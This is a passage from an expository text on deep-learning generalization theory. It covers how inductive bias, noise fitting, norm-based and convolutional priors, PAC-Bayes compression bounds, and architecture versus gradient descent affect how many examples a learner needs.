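Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove that in this frozen case one bias-variance formula covers double descent, benign overfitting and ridge regression, which differ only in one setting of the formula. The formula describes how far training has moved the outputs in each direction of the kernel, where a direction is a pattern of changes across the training examples. Training quickly fits patterns with large eigenvalues, meaning patterns that many weights can produce together, and barely fits those with eigenvalues near zero.

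They also prove that if training doesn't move the outputs at all in some direction, noise in that direction doesn't affect any prediction for a new input. This explains only why unfitted noise is harmless. Benign overfitting concerns noise that the network does fit, so explaining it requires eigenvalues that are small but not zero, as in the example of the 10,000 weak features above.

Most networks in use change their features during training. Lavie and colleagues describe how the kernel then adapts to the target function, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the starting kernel suits the task poorly. In the earlier example, training can turn weak features that carry signal into strong ones. How well the inductive bias matches the task then depends partly on the data, so we can't determine it from the network's design alone.

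Litman and Guo extend their theory to networks whose kernel changes during training. For squared error, they prove that the change in a network's predictions on new inputs is an exact linear function of the change in its outputs on the training examples, however much the kernel changes. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the changes calculated from this function had a correlation of 0.991 with the network's actual changes and a relative error of 0.165. But the function depends on the path that training took, so we can calculate it only after training and can't use it to predict how many examples a network will need.

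Litman and Guo also give a reason why ordinary training might suppress noise even when features change. Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in every batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the length of training. Random differences between batches push in varying directions, so their effect grows only with the square root of that length. Training 100 times as long therefore multiplies the effect of the pattern by 100 and that of the batch differences by 10. Accidents of the training set as a whole also push the weights consistently. Under a stability condition, Litman and Guo bound the effect of these accidents by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of examples n, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

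## When a stronger inductive bias raises variance

For minimum-norm regression, premise 2 held once we measured the strength of the inductive bias by the learner's preference for small solutions. But the premise can still fail under this kind of measure. For some learners that fit noisy training data exactly, a stronger preference can raise the variance even when it favors the true function.

### Fitting noise with a sparse solution

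Suppose a learner has one training example with 100 features. The true output is zero, but noise makes the observed output 1. The first feature is 1.1 and the other 99 are 1. Among the linear models that fit this example exactly, the minimum-ℓ2 fit has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and it gives every feature a coefficient of about 0.01. The minimum-ℓ1 fit has the smallest sum of absolute values, and it gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.91 and the others zero. If the features of a new example are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess error is the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 0.01 for the minimum-ℓ2 fit and 0.83 for the minimum-ℓ1 fit.

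The minimum-ℓ1 fit favours sparse solutions, so it has the stronger inductive bias for tasks in which few features matter. But it has at most as many nonzero coefficients as there are training examples, and it must fit all the noise with them. The minimum-ℓ2 fit spreads the noise over all the features, so the noise does little harm to predictions on new inputs.

Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, calculate the cost for Gaussian features. If the true function is sparse, the noise has variance σ² and the number of features d is much larger than the number of examples n, then for the minimum-ℓ1 fit

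excess error ≈ σ²/ln(d/n)

With 400 examples, 20,000 features and noise of variance 1, the minimum-ℓ1 fit has an error of 0.26. If the outputs are pure noise, all of this error is variance, because the average prediction is zero, which is correct. The minimum-ℓ2 fit has a variance of 0.02 here, by the formula from the previous section. To lower the variance to 0.1 with 400 examples, the minimum-ℓ2 fit needs about 4,400 features and the minimum-ℓ1 fit needs about 8.8 million.

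The minimum-ℓ1 fit is much better at finding a signal. Suppose one of the 20,000 features has a coefficient of 1 and the rest have no effect. Without noise, the minimum-ℓ1 fit finds this coefficient exactly, while the minimum-ℓ2 fit recovers only 2% of it on average and has an excess error of 0.98. With noise of variance 1, the excess error is about 0.26 for the minimum-ℓ1 fit and 1.00 for the minimum-ℓ2 fit. The stronger bias still gives lower total error, although its variance from noise is about 12 times as large.

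An intermediate inductive bias can give lower error than a stronger or weaker one. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) studies exact fits to noisy data that minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values raised to a power p. The bias towards sparsity is strongest at p = 1 and weakest at p = 2. Suppose only one feature matters and the number of features grows as n², where n is the number of examples. At p = 2, the error doesn't fall with more data. At p = 1, it falls as 1/ln n, so halving it means squaring the number of examples, for instance from 1,000 to a million. At p = 1.1, it falls roughly as n^(−0.7), so halving it takes about 2.7 times as many examples. The rate for p = 1.1 holds for large n and leaves out constants, which may be large.

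In noisy simulations with 100 examples and 5,000 features, Donhauser and colleagues found the lowest error at a p between 1 and 2, where squared bias and variance were about equal. Without noise, p = 1 was best. On a leukaemia data set with 72 cases and 7,070 features, randomly flipping some training labels moved the best p from 1 to a value between 1 and 2.

More recent work shows how much these results depend on the setting. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, replace the Gaussian features with features that take only two values, plus or minus a constant. With an enormous number of such features and a suitable noise distribution, there is at least a one-in-five chance that the excess error of the minimum-ℓ1 fit is above σ²·ln(n)/9, a bound that grows with more data. This happens because every possible pattern of signs appears among the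 features, so the learner minimises its largest residual instead of the average one, and a single extreme noise value can determine the result.

For p above 1, Barzilai and Shamir prove that an exact fit can be harmless even when the features are not Gaussian, but their guarantee requires more weak features to absorb the noise as p approaches 1. With 100 examples, it requires far more than 100 weak features at p = 2, far more than 1,000 at p = 1.5 and far more than 10¹¹ at p = 1.1. This condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

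More data can also raise test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, ran simulations with 50,000 features and values of p from 1.1 to 1.9. At p = 1.1, the test error rose as they added examples and fell only later, most clearly when 5,000 features mattered. In general, no single strength of bias is best for exact fits. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, derive the lowest error that such a fit can reach with Gaussian features. This minimum depends on the noise, the ratio of parameters to examples, the variances of the features and the distribution of the true coefficients.

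### Filter size in convolutional kernels

In *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation*, Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for kernel regression, the similarity-based method described earlier. Each input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The kernel compares two inputs one window of q neighbouring positions at a time and averages the comparisons over all d windows. The learned function can therefore combine positions nonlinearly only if they lie in the same window, so a smaller q is a stronger inductive bias.

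In the main illustration, the true function is the product of the input's first two numbers, so even a small filter can represent it. The number of examples is proportional to d² and the noise variance to d^(−0.6), but the theorem also covers other powers of d. It gives the error only up to constant factors, and it defines variance as the change in predictions due to noise, with the training inputs held fixed.

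About dq pairs of positions share a window, and the learner treats the products of these pairs alike. With d² examples, an exact fit misses about dq/d² = q/d of the true product, so the squared bias is about (q/d)² and always falls as the filter gets smaller.

The variance depends on how many products are available to absorb noise. There are about dq² products of three positions in a window, about dq³ products of four, and so on. If a group of products has far fewer members than there are examples, the learner can estimate all of their coefficients accurately. A group with far more members than examples can absorb the noise almost harmlessly, like the many weak features in benign overfitting. Let M be the size of the largest group with fewer than n members. The next group has about qM members, and

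variance ≈ noise variance × (M/n + n/(qM))

The two terms in the brackets multiply to 1/q, so their sum is at least 2/√q. With a filter size of q = 400, the variance can be as low as about a tenth of the noise. With q = 25, it is at least about two fifths, because a learner with a small filter has too few patterns over which to spread the noise.

The table shows the illustration's results as powers of d, so a more negative exponent means a smaller error. The last column is for ridge regularisation with the best possible penalty, which lets the learner leave some of the noise unfitted.

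| Filter size | Squared bias, exact fit | Variance, exact fit | Total error, exact fit | Total error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d^0.9 | d^−0.2 | d^−0.7 | d^−0.2 | d^−0.2 |
| d^0.7 | d^−0.6 | d^−0.9 | d^−0.6 | d^−0.6 |
| d^0.6 | d^−0.8 | d^−0.8 | d^−0.8 | d^−0.8 |
| d^0.45 | d^−1.1 | d^−0.7 | d^−0.7 | d^−0.8 |
| d^0.35 | d^−1.3 | d^−0.65 | d^−0.65 | d^−0.9 |

Shrinking the filter from d^0.9 to d^0.7 lowers the variance, as premise 2 predicts. Shrinking it further, from d^0.7 to d^0.35, raises the variance while the squared bias keeps falling. The variance fluctuates as it rises, because the number of examples is sometimes close to a group size and sometimes between two, but each low point is higher than the one before.

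Squared bias and variance are equal at a filter size of d^0.6. Exact fitting is harmful with filters smaller than this. With larger filters it is harmless, meaning that its error shrinks at the same rate as with the best penalty.

Aerni and colleagues also prove that above the threshold, a learner must fit some of the noise to perform best. The true function has a training error equal to the noise variance, so a learner with a lower training error has fitted some of the noise. Above the threshold, the best-tuned ridge learner's training error is below the noise variance by a constant factor, because a penalty heavy enough to keep out the noise would also remove too much of the signal. Below the threshold, the best-tuned learner's training error approaches the noise variance, so it fits almost none of the noise.

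### Networks trained on wrong labels

The theorem covers kernels, whose features stay fixed. Aerni and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave the same way, using generated images of 32 by 32 pixels that each showed ten circles or ten crosses at random positions. The shapes were at most five pixels wide, so a network could tell them apart with 5 by 5 filters. The researchers trained networks with different filter sizes on 200 images, 20% of them mislabeled. Each network had one convolutional layer, kept only each filter's strongest response in the image, and passed these responses through two ordinary layers.

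All the networks eventually fitted every label, including the 40 wrong ones. The researchers compared them with versions of the same networks stopped when test error was lowest. When all the labels were correct, the smallest filters gave the lowest test error and early stopping made no difference. When some were wrong, early stopping helped networks with small filters a lot, but the benefit disappeared as the filters grew.

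The early-stopped networks with small filters classified all 40 wrongly labelled training images correctly, while the networks with large filters did best after fitting all 40 wrong labels. A likely reason is that a large filter can memorise the arrangement of shapes in one image, which no other image shares. A small filter covers only a patch, so to fit a wrong label it has to respond to some detail of a circle or cross that also appears in many other images.

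Double descent does not seem to explain this, although small filters have fewer weights and could put the networks near the interpolation threshold. Aerni and colleagues tested this by making the convolutional layer up to 16 times as wide. With 1,024 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, the test error was 0.0062% with early stopping and 3.6% after an exact fit. Doubling the number of filters, and so the weights, hardly narrowed the gap, with errors of 0.0049% and 3.4%. A network with 512 small filters also has more weights than one with 128 filters of 27 by 27 pixels, yet only the small-filter network benefits from early stopping.

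In a second experiment, the inductive bias was invariance to rotation. The task was to classify satellite images into ten types of land use, which don't depend on the image's orientation. Aerni and colleagues took 7,680 training images, gave 20% of them a wrong label, and added up to 12 rotated copies of each with the same label. More rotations lowered the test error when the labels were correct. When some were wrong, more rotations widened the gap between an exact fit and early stopping, and two orientations per image were enough to make exact fitting harmful. With 12 rotations, the early-stopped networks fit almost none of the wrong labels, whereas with a single orientation they did best after fitting more than half of them. Networks with four times as many weights showed the same pattern.

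These experiments measured only test error, so they don't show directly that variance caused the harm, but the harm appears where the kernel theorem predicts. Donhauser and colleagues found a related pattern with kernels modelled on convolutional networks, trained on 500 handwritten digits. The shallowest kernel was best without added noise, but a medium depth was best with wrong labels.

### Learners that stop short of an exact fit

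A learner does not have to fit noisy data exactly. Donhauser and colleagues recommend regularised learners for such data in practice, and note that with the right amount of regularisation, the strongest matched bias usually does best.

Sparse regression shows how strongly regularisation affects the number of examples needed. The threshold rule described earlier and the minimum-ℓ1 fit both assume that few features matter. The threshold rule sets small estimates to zero, so it leaves most of the noise unfitted. The table compares the two methods' approximate excess errors when one of 20,000 features matters and the noise variance is 1.

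| Examples | Minimum-ℓ1 exact fit | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The threshold rule reaches a tolerance of 0.1 with about 210 examples. The exact fit gets further from that tolerance as the training set grows, because each new example adds noise to fit and ln(d/n) falls. Premise 2 holds for the threshold rule, since assuming sparsity gives it a much lower variance than least squares.

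In the kernel theorem, regularisation restores the conclusion of the standard argument but only partly restores premise 2. The error with the best penalty falls or stays the same at each step down the last column, so the smallest filter in the table is the best one. But the variance at the best penalty doesn't fall steadily as the inductive bias gets stronger. It is d^−0.9 for a filter size of d^0.7, d^−0.8 for d^0.45 and d^−0.9 for d^0.35. The smallest filter does best because it has very little statistical bias to begin with, so it can tolerate a heavy penalty, which lowers its variance from d^−0.65 to d^−0.9.

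The benefit depends on tuning the penalty or the stopping time well. Aerni and colleagues chose the stopping time using the true test error, which is not available in practice. Practitioners usually estimate it on held-out examples, which then can't be used for training.

Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, propose a rule for stopping boosting early that needs no held-out data. Boosting builds a predictor in small steps, each time increasing the weight of the feature that correlates most with the remaining error. If it runs to the end, it reaches the minimum-ℓ1 fit, whose variance falls at the same slow logarithmic rate as features are added. Their rule stops it when the largest correlation drops to twice the level that noise alone could plausibly produce. They prove that if the stopped learner's coefficients are not much larger in total than the true ones,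 its error on the training inputs shrinks at the best possible rate, about 1/√n. They could not prove this condition from their other assumptions, and the rule requires an estimate of the noise variance.

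## Soft preferences in place of restricted models

The learners that coped best with noisy data in the last section strongly preferred some functions but could still choose others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends this approach in general. Wilson argues that a designer never needs to remove functions from the hypothesis class. The learner should be able to output almost any function, but favour simple ones among those that fit the data about equally well. According to Wilson, large neural networks generalise for this reason, as do much older models, and decades-old theorems already cover both.

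### A polynomial with rising penalties

Wilson's main example is fitting a curve with a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to order 15. The learner minimises

misfit to the data + the sum of γ^j·w_j² over all orders j

where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁵ costs as much as a coefficient of about 90 on x², so the learner uses a high power only if it improves the fit a lot. Wilson compared this polynomial with an ordinary 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one on three problems of different complexity, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every training-set size.

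We can estimate how many examples this saves with the earlier formula for a guess that counts as k observations. Suppose the 16 terms are uncorrelated in the training set, each has variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The penalty on the coefficient of order j acts like 2^j observations of the value zero. The true function has coefficients of 1 on orders 0 to 2. In one version, it also has a coefficient of 0.3 on order 8. The table gives the approximate number of examples needed for a tolerance of 0.05.

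| True function | Orders 0 to 2 only | All 16 orders, no penalty | All 16 orders, rising penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 0 to 2 | 60 | 320 | 124 |
| Orders 0 to 2, and order 8 | never | 320 | 259 |

The soft preference needs fewer examples than the unpenalised polynomial in both cases, and unlike the hard constraint, it always reaches the tolerance. But when the hard constraint is exactly right, the soft preference needs about twice as many examples as the hard constraint does. Wilson's experiments suggest a smaller difference, and its size depends on how fast the penalties rise.

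The penalised polynomial has 16 coefficients, but the data determine only some of them. The effective dimension counts these by summing n/(n + 2^j) over the 16 orders, so a coefficient counts as nearly 1 when n is much larger than its penalty, 2^j, and nearly 0 when n is much smaller. The total is 3.9 with 10 examples, 7.2 with 100 and 13.5 with 10,000. The penalties therefore matter less as the data grows, as the catalogue guess does in the scale example.

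For a neural network, the same formula uses the curvature of the training error in each direction of weight space. Wilson shows that as a residual network, a common type of image classifier, gets wider, its effective dimension rises until the network can fit the data exactly, then falls along with the test error. This supports the idea that larger networks can have a stronger preference for simple functions. But rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing its predictions, so the effective dimension is only a guide.

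Bishop's 2006 textbook concluded instead that the data favour a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this to Bishop's choice of the same penalty for coefficients of every order. A high-order polynomial is unlikely to generate ordinary data if its coefficients are all equally large, but it plausibly could if they shrink as the order increases.

### Preferring a symmetry without imposing it

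The same approach can soften the constraints of a network's design. Wilson suggests giving a fully connected network a soft preference for being convolutional by penalising weights that a convolutional network would lack and differences between weights that it would share. In 2021, Finzi, Benton and Wilson introduced residual pathway priors, a more practical way to build in soft preferences for symmetries in general.

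According to Wilson, a network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often predicted molecular properties as well as one with the symmetry built in, and it became almost exactly symmetric after seeing very little data. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the network with the soft preference did much better. Wilson gives no sample sizes for these results. In the larger molecular comparisons described earlier, networks with built-in symmetry often still did better than unconstrained ones, although only Elhag and colleagues gave the unconstrained network a penalty that favoured symmetry.

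A hard constraint can also hold only approximately. Convolutional networks lose some of their translation symmetry through aliasing, a distortion caused by reducing an image's resolution. Wilson notes that trained vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do.

### A sample-size bound for preferences

The finite-class bound depends on the class only through its size, so it can't reflect a preference among the functions. To include one, we give each function h a weight P(h) before seeing any data. These weights, which must sum to at most 1, are called the prior. For a learner that fits every training example, the earlier proof needs only a small change.

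1. If a function's error rate is above some limit, it agrees with all n examples with probability at most e^(−n × limit).
2. Give each function h its own limit, (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. The probability in step 1 is then at most P(h)δ.
3. The weights add up to at most 1, so the probability that any function fits all the examples while exceeding its own limit is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the function h that the learner returns therefore has an error rate of at most ε if

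n ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/ε

Equal weights of 1/|H| recover the finite-class bound. Unequal weights also allow an infinite class, as long as we can list its members one by one. Neural networks stored on a computer meet this condition because their weights have finite precision.

A learner must again learn a yes-or-no function of 20 inputs, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It stores its function as a table with one adjustable entry for each of the 1,048,576 input combinations, so it can represent every function. Prior A divides half of the total weight equally among the conjunctions, such as "input 3 is on and input 7 is off". Prior B divides that half among parity rules on two or more inputs, such as "an even number of inputs 2, 5 and 9 are on". Both priors divide the other half equally among all functions.

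| Function the learner returns | Examples needed, prior A | Examples needed, prior B |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction | 257 | 7.3 million |
| A parity rule | 7.3 million | 176 |
| Any other function | 7.3 million | 7.3 million |

The hypothesis class and the number of parameters are the same throughout the table, so the differences come only from the prior weight of the function returned. A hard restriction to conjunctions needed 250 examples, so keeping all the other functions available requires only seven more. But this holds only if the learner returns a function with a high weight. If it memorises 257 examples and guesses on all other inputs, its function will almost certainly be in the last row, even if a conjunction would also have fitted the examples.

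Wilson states the bound for learners that make some training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases is at most

training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a learner that draws its function at random from a distribution Q over good solutions. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior P to Q. If Q is spread evenly over a million functions with equal prior weights, this term is smaller by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, because the learner doesn't have to single out one of them. The reduction could be large for neural networks, where many weight settings work about equally well.

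### Using file size as the prior

One possible prior gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. A function whose shortest computer program is K bits long gets a weight of 2^(−K). Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, but any compressed file that reproduces the function gives an upper limit on K. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. To get a guarantee for a large network, we train it by any method, compress it and put the file size into the formula.

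Suppose there are 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05. A network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an error rate at most 0.24 above its training error. Lowering this bound to 0.1 requires compressing the network to about 175 bytes. For a million uncompressed 32-bit weights, the formula gives a bound of 14.9, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Getting a useful guarantee for a large network is therefore difficult. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues did so in 2022, showing with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier. Some of these bounds get tighter as networks grow, because larger trained networks can compress to smaller files. But a limit of 16.6% can't distinguish a network with an error rate of 4% from one with 6%, so we can't use it to tell which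 of two good networks needs fewer examples.

The bound does separate learning from memorising. A network that fits n random yes-or-no labels has to store about n bits, so the bound on the gap is at least √(ln 2/2), or about 0.59, which guarantees nothing better than guessing. The network's VC dimension is the same for random labels as for real ones, so bounds based on it can't make this distinction.

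### Where the prior comes from

These guarantees hold only if we choose the prior before seeing the data. Otherwise, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, we could look at the examples, pick a function that fits them perfectly, and give it all the weight. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula would then give a sample size of only 30, whatever the task.

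The theory also doesn't determine which prior to choose. Prior A and prior B are equally legitimate, and so is one that gives long programs more weight. Sterkenburg points out that the length of a description depends on the language, so a short description isn't a neutral mark of simplicity. Wilson answers that translating from one programming language to another adds at most the length of a compiler to the description, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. With 50,000 images, however, one kilobyte was already enough to produce a gap of 0.24.

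Sterkenburg nevertheless defends a preference for simplicity as a good bet. Suppose there are 100 nested hypothesis classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. One learner picks the best fit from the largest class. The other uses structural risk minimisation, which adds a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the smallest class containing the function. Up to a shared constant factor, the first learner's sample-size bound is 100 + ln(1/δ). If the best function is in the 25th class, the second learner's bound is 25 + ln 100 + ln(1/δ), about a third as large. If the best function is only in the 100th class, the second learner's bound is about 5% larger than the first's.

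The preference therefore adds little to the number of samples needed if it is wrong and reduces it a lot if it is right. This is less reassuring if the largest class was already too big for a useful guarantee. Sterkenburg replies that if the learner then selects a function from one of the largest classes, or one with a high training error, we have reason to think that our ordering of the classes suits the task badly.

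Sterkenburg also proves that some preference beyond fit is necessary when a class has infinite VC dimension. Suppose a learner gets m examples drawn from 2m equally likely inputs, and a third of the labels are wrong at random. If it minimises its training error, it has to copy every wrong label on an input that appears only once in the examples. With probability above 1/45, its error rate is then at least 1/48 higher than the true function's, however large m is.

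This result applies even if the learner picks the simplest of all the exact fits. Wilson recommends preferring simplicity while still allowing the learner to fit noise, but this doesn't make exact fitting safe in every case. The proof uses the worst distribution for each number of examples, so it doesn't show that exact fitting fails on typical tasks. Sterkenburg covers only yes-or-no classification and leaves for later work the networks that predict well without an explicit penalty.

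### Measuring the preference

Saying that a network predicts well because it prefers functions like the true one explains little unless we can measure that preference separately, since we can always say this afterwards. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* defines the inductive bias a task requires as the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen function that fits the training data also reaches a target error on new cases. In the lamp example, eight functions fitted the five observations and only one was right, so the learner needed log₂ 8 = 3 bits of inductive bias. A sixth observation would leave four functions and reduce the requirement to 2 bits.

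For real tasks, the 2023 paper could only approximate an upper bound. For ImageNet, a large image-recognition task, this was around 10⁴¹ bits, far more than any model could store. In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability more directly. They drew many functions from a chosen space, fitted a standard curve to the distribution of the functions' test errors, and used the curve to estimate how rare a good function is. They did this for two spaces, one of functions from a kernel method and the other of fully connected neural networks trained from different random starts.

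| Task | 2023 upper bound (bits) | Kernel functions (bits) | Neural networks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327 |
| New characters, one example each | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,926 |

Choosing neural networks instead of kernel functions supplies about 2,340 of the bits that the photograph task requires. It supplies far fewer on the character task, where the learner has to compare each new character with the labelled examples, because a plain network has no built-in tendency to make that comparison.

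A probability of 2⁻³²⁷ is far too small to observe by sampling, so the estimates for the photographs depend on the fitted curve being right well beyond the functions that Boopathy and colleagues sampled. They also trained the networks by gradient descent, so their measure combines the preferences of the architecture with those of the training method.

Both papers compute a model's score from its own test error. The score therefore restates that error in bits and can't explain it. On CIFAR-10, a linear model and the convolutional network AlexNet both score 0 bits in the 2024 paper, because random networks from the space do at least as well. In the 2023 paper, a large vision transformer gets the highest score on ImageNet. Its developers had first trained it on a much bigger image collection, so the measure counts extra data as inductive bias.

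### Architecture or gradient descent

A network's preference for simple functions could come from its architecture or from the way gradient descent searches for weights. To separate the two, researchers use a procedure called guess and check. They draw all the weights at random, repeat until a network fits the training data, and then test it. If networks found this way predict well, the architecture must be responsible.

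Wilson credits the architecture for good generalization, citing experiments by Chiang and colleagues in which networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data did about as well as trained ones. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also describes evidence that small-batch gradient descent behaves much like such a random draw, and mentions cases where the bias of gradient descent itself doesn't help.

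In *Neural Redshift*, Teney et al. (2024) found that untrained networks with random weights strongly favour functions of some levels of complexity over others. The preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), and other designs can favour any level of complexity.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves that randomly drawn networks that fit the data typically predict well if a narrow network generated the data. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend this result from weights with a limited set of values to continuous weights. Their large network has W units in each of D layers, and a small network with w units in each of d layers could also explain the data. The large network can imitate the small one by using w units per layer and ignoring the rest. Only the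 incoming weights of those w units need particular values, and the others can be anything.

With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, about 100,000 of the 10 million weights are constrained. Copies of the small network therefore make up a large share of the networks that fit the data, just as conjunctions had a large share of the weight under prior A. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to w·d·W·D, so it depends partly on the size of the small network. It also grows in proportion to the width of the large one, so the number of parameters still matters.

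Madhow and Wang's guarantee still holds when some labels are wrong, but it weakens quickly. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is roughly that fraction multiplied by the network's width. With 1% wrong labels, the bound reaches 100% at a width of about 100 units, so it is uninformative for wider networks.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check can also fail. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, a table of numbers built from a few underlying patterns, from fewer measurements than it has entries. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices. As these matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data, whereas gradient descent is known to do well. A product of very wide random matrices has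 nearly independent entries, so the measurements give almost no information about the rest of the table, just as five lamp settings gave none about the other three. But as the number of matrices grows, guess and check improves until its predictions are perfect.

This doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang. The theorem about width requires a linear network or one whose units respond symmetrically to positive and negative inputs, and ReLUs don't respond symmetrically.

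Experiments on ordinary networks have also given mixed results. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), widening the networks improved those trained by gradient descent but left the randomly drawn ones mostly unchanged, so gradient descent was adding its own preference. Adding depth made both kinds worse, which suggests the architecture was the cause. These tests covered only two-class tasks with few examples, because guess and check takes too long on larger ones. The same researchers found flaws in the design of Chiang and colleagues' earlier comparison, according to Alexander and colleagues.

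A neural network's architecture can supply a useful preference among functions without gradient descent, but how much gradient descent adds depends on the network's width, depth and type of unit. The preferences of randomly drawn networks may therefore differ from those of a trained network.

### A better measure of strength

For penalised linear models, Wilson's account restates the bias-variance argument. If the noise variance is 1, the variance from noise is at most the effective dimension divided by n. Premise 2 therefore holds when strength is measured by effective dimension, as it did for Curth and colleagues' effective parameters. Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer because a penalised polynomial can have both low bias and low variance. It can when the penalties suit the function, as they did in the example.

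Like the finite-class bound, the bound with prior weights doesn't involve variance, so it is a different argument from the bias-variance tradeoff. It also better handles the cases where premise 2 failed. A convolutional network with small filters can fit wrong labels only by using functions that a prior favouring small patterns would give little weight. When it does, the bound requires more examples, even though the preference is strong and matches the task. The bound depends on the weight of the function that the learner returns, so a strong preference helps only if the learner follows it.

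This makes prior weight a better measure of an inductive bias's strength than the number of parameters, but it doesn't replace the bias-variance account. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, which the decomposition gives exactly. We also can't use the bound to predict from the design alone how many examples the network will need, because we have to train the network to know which function it returns.
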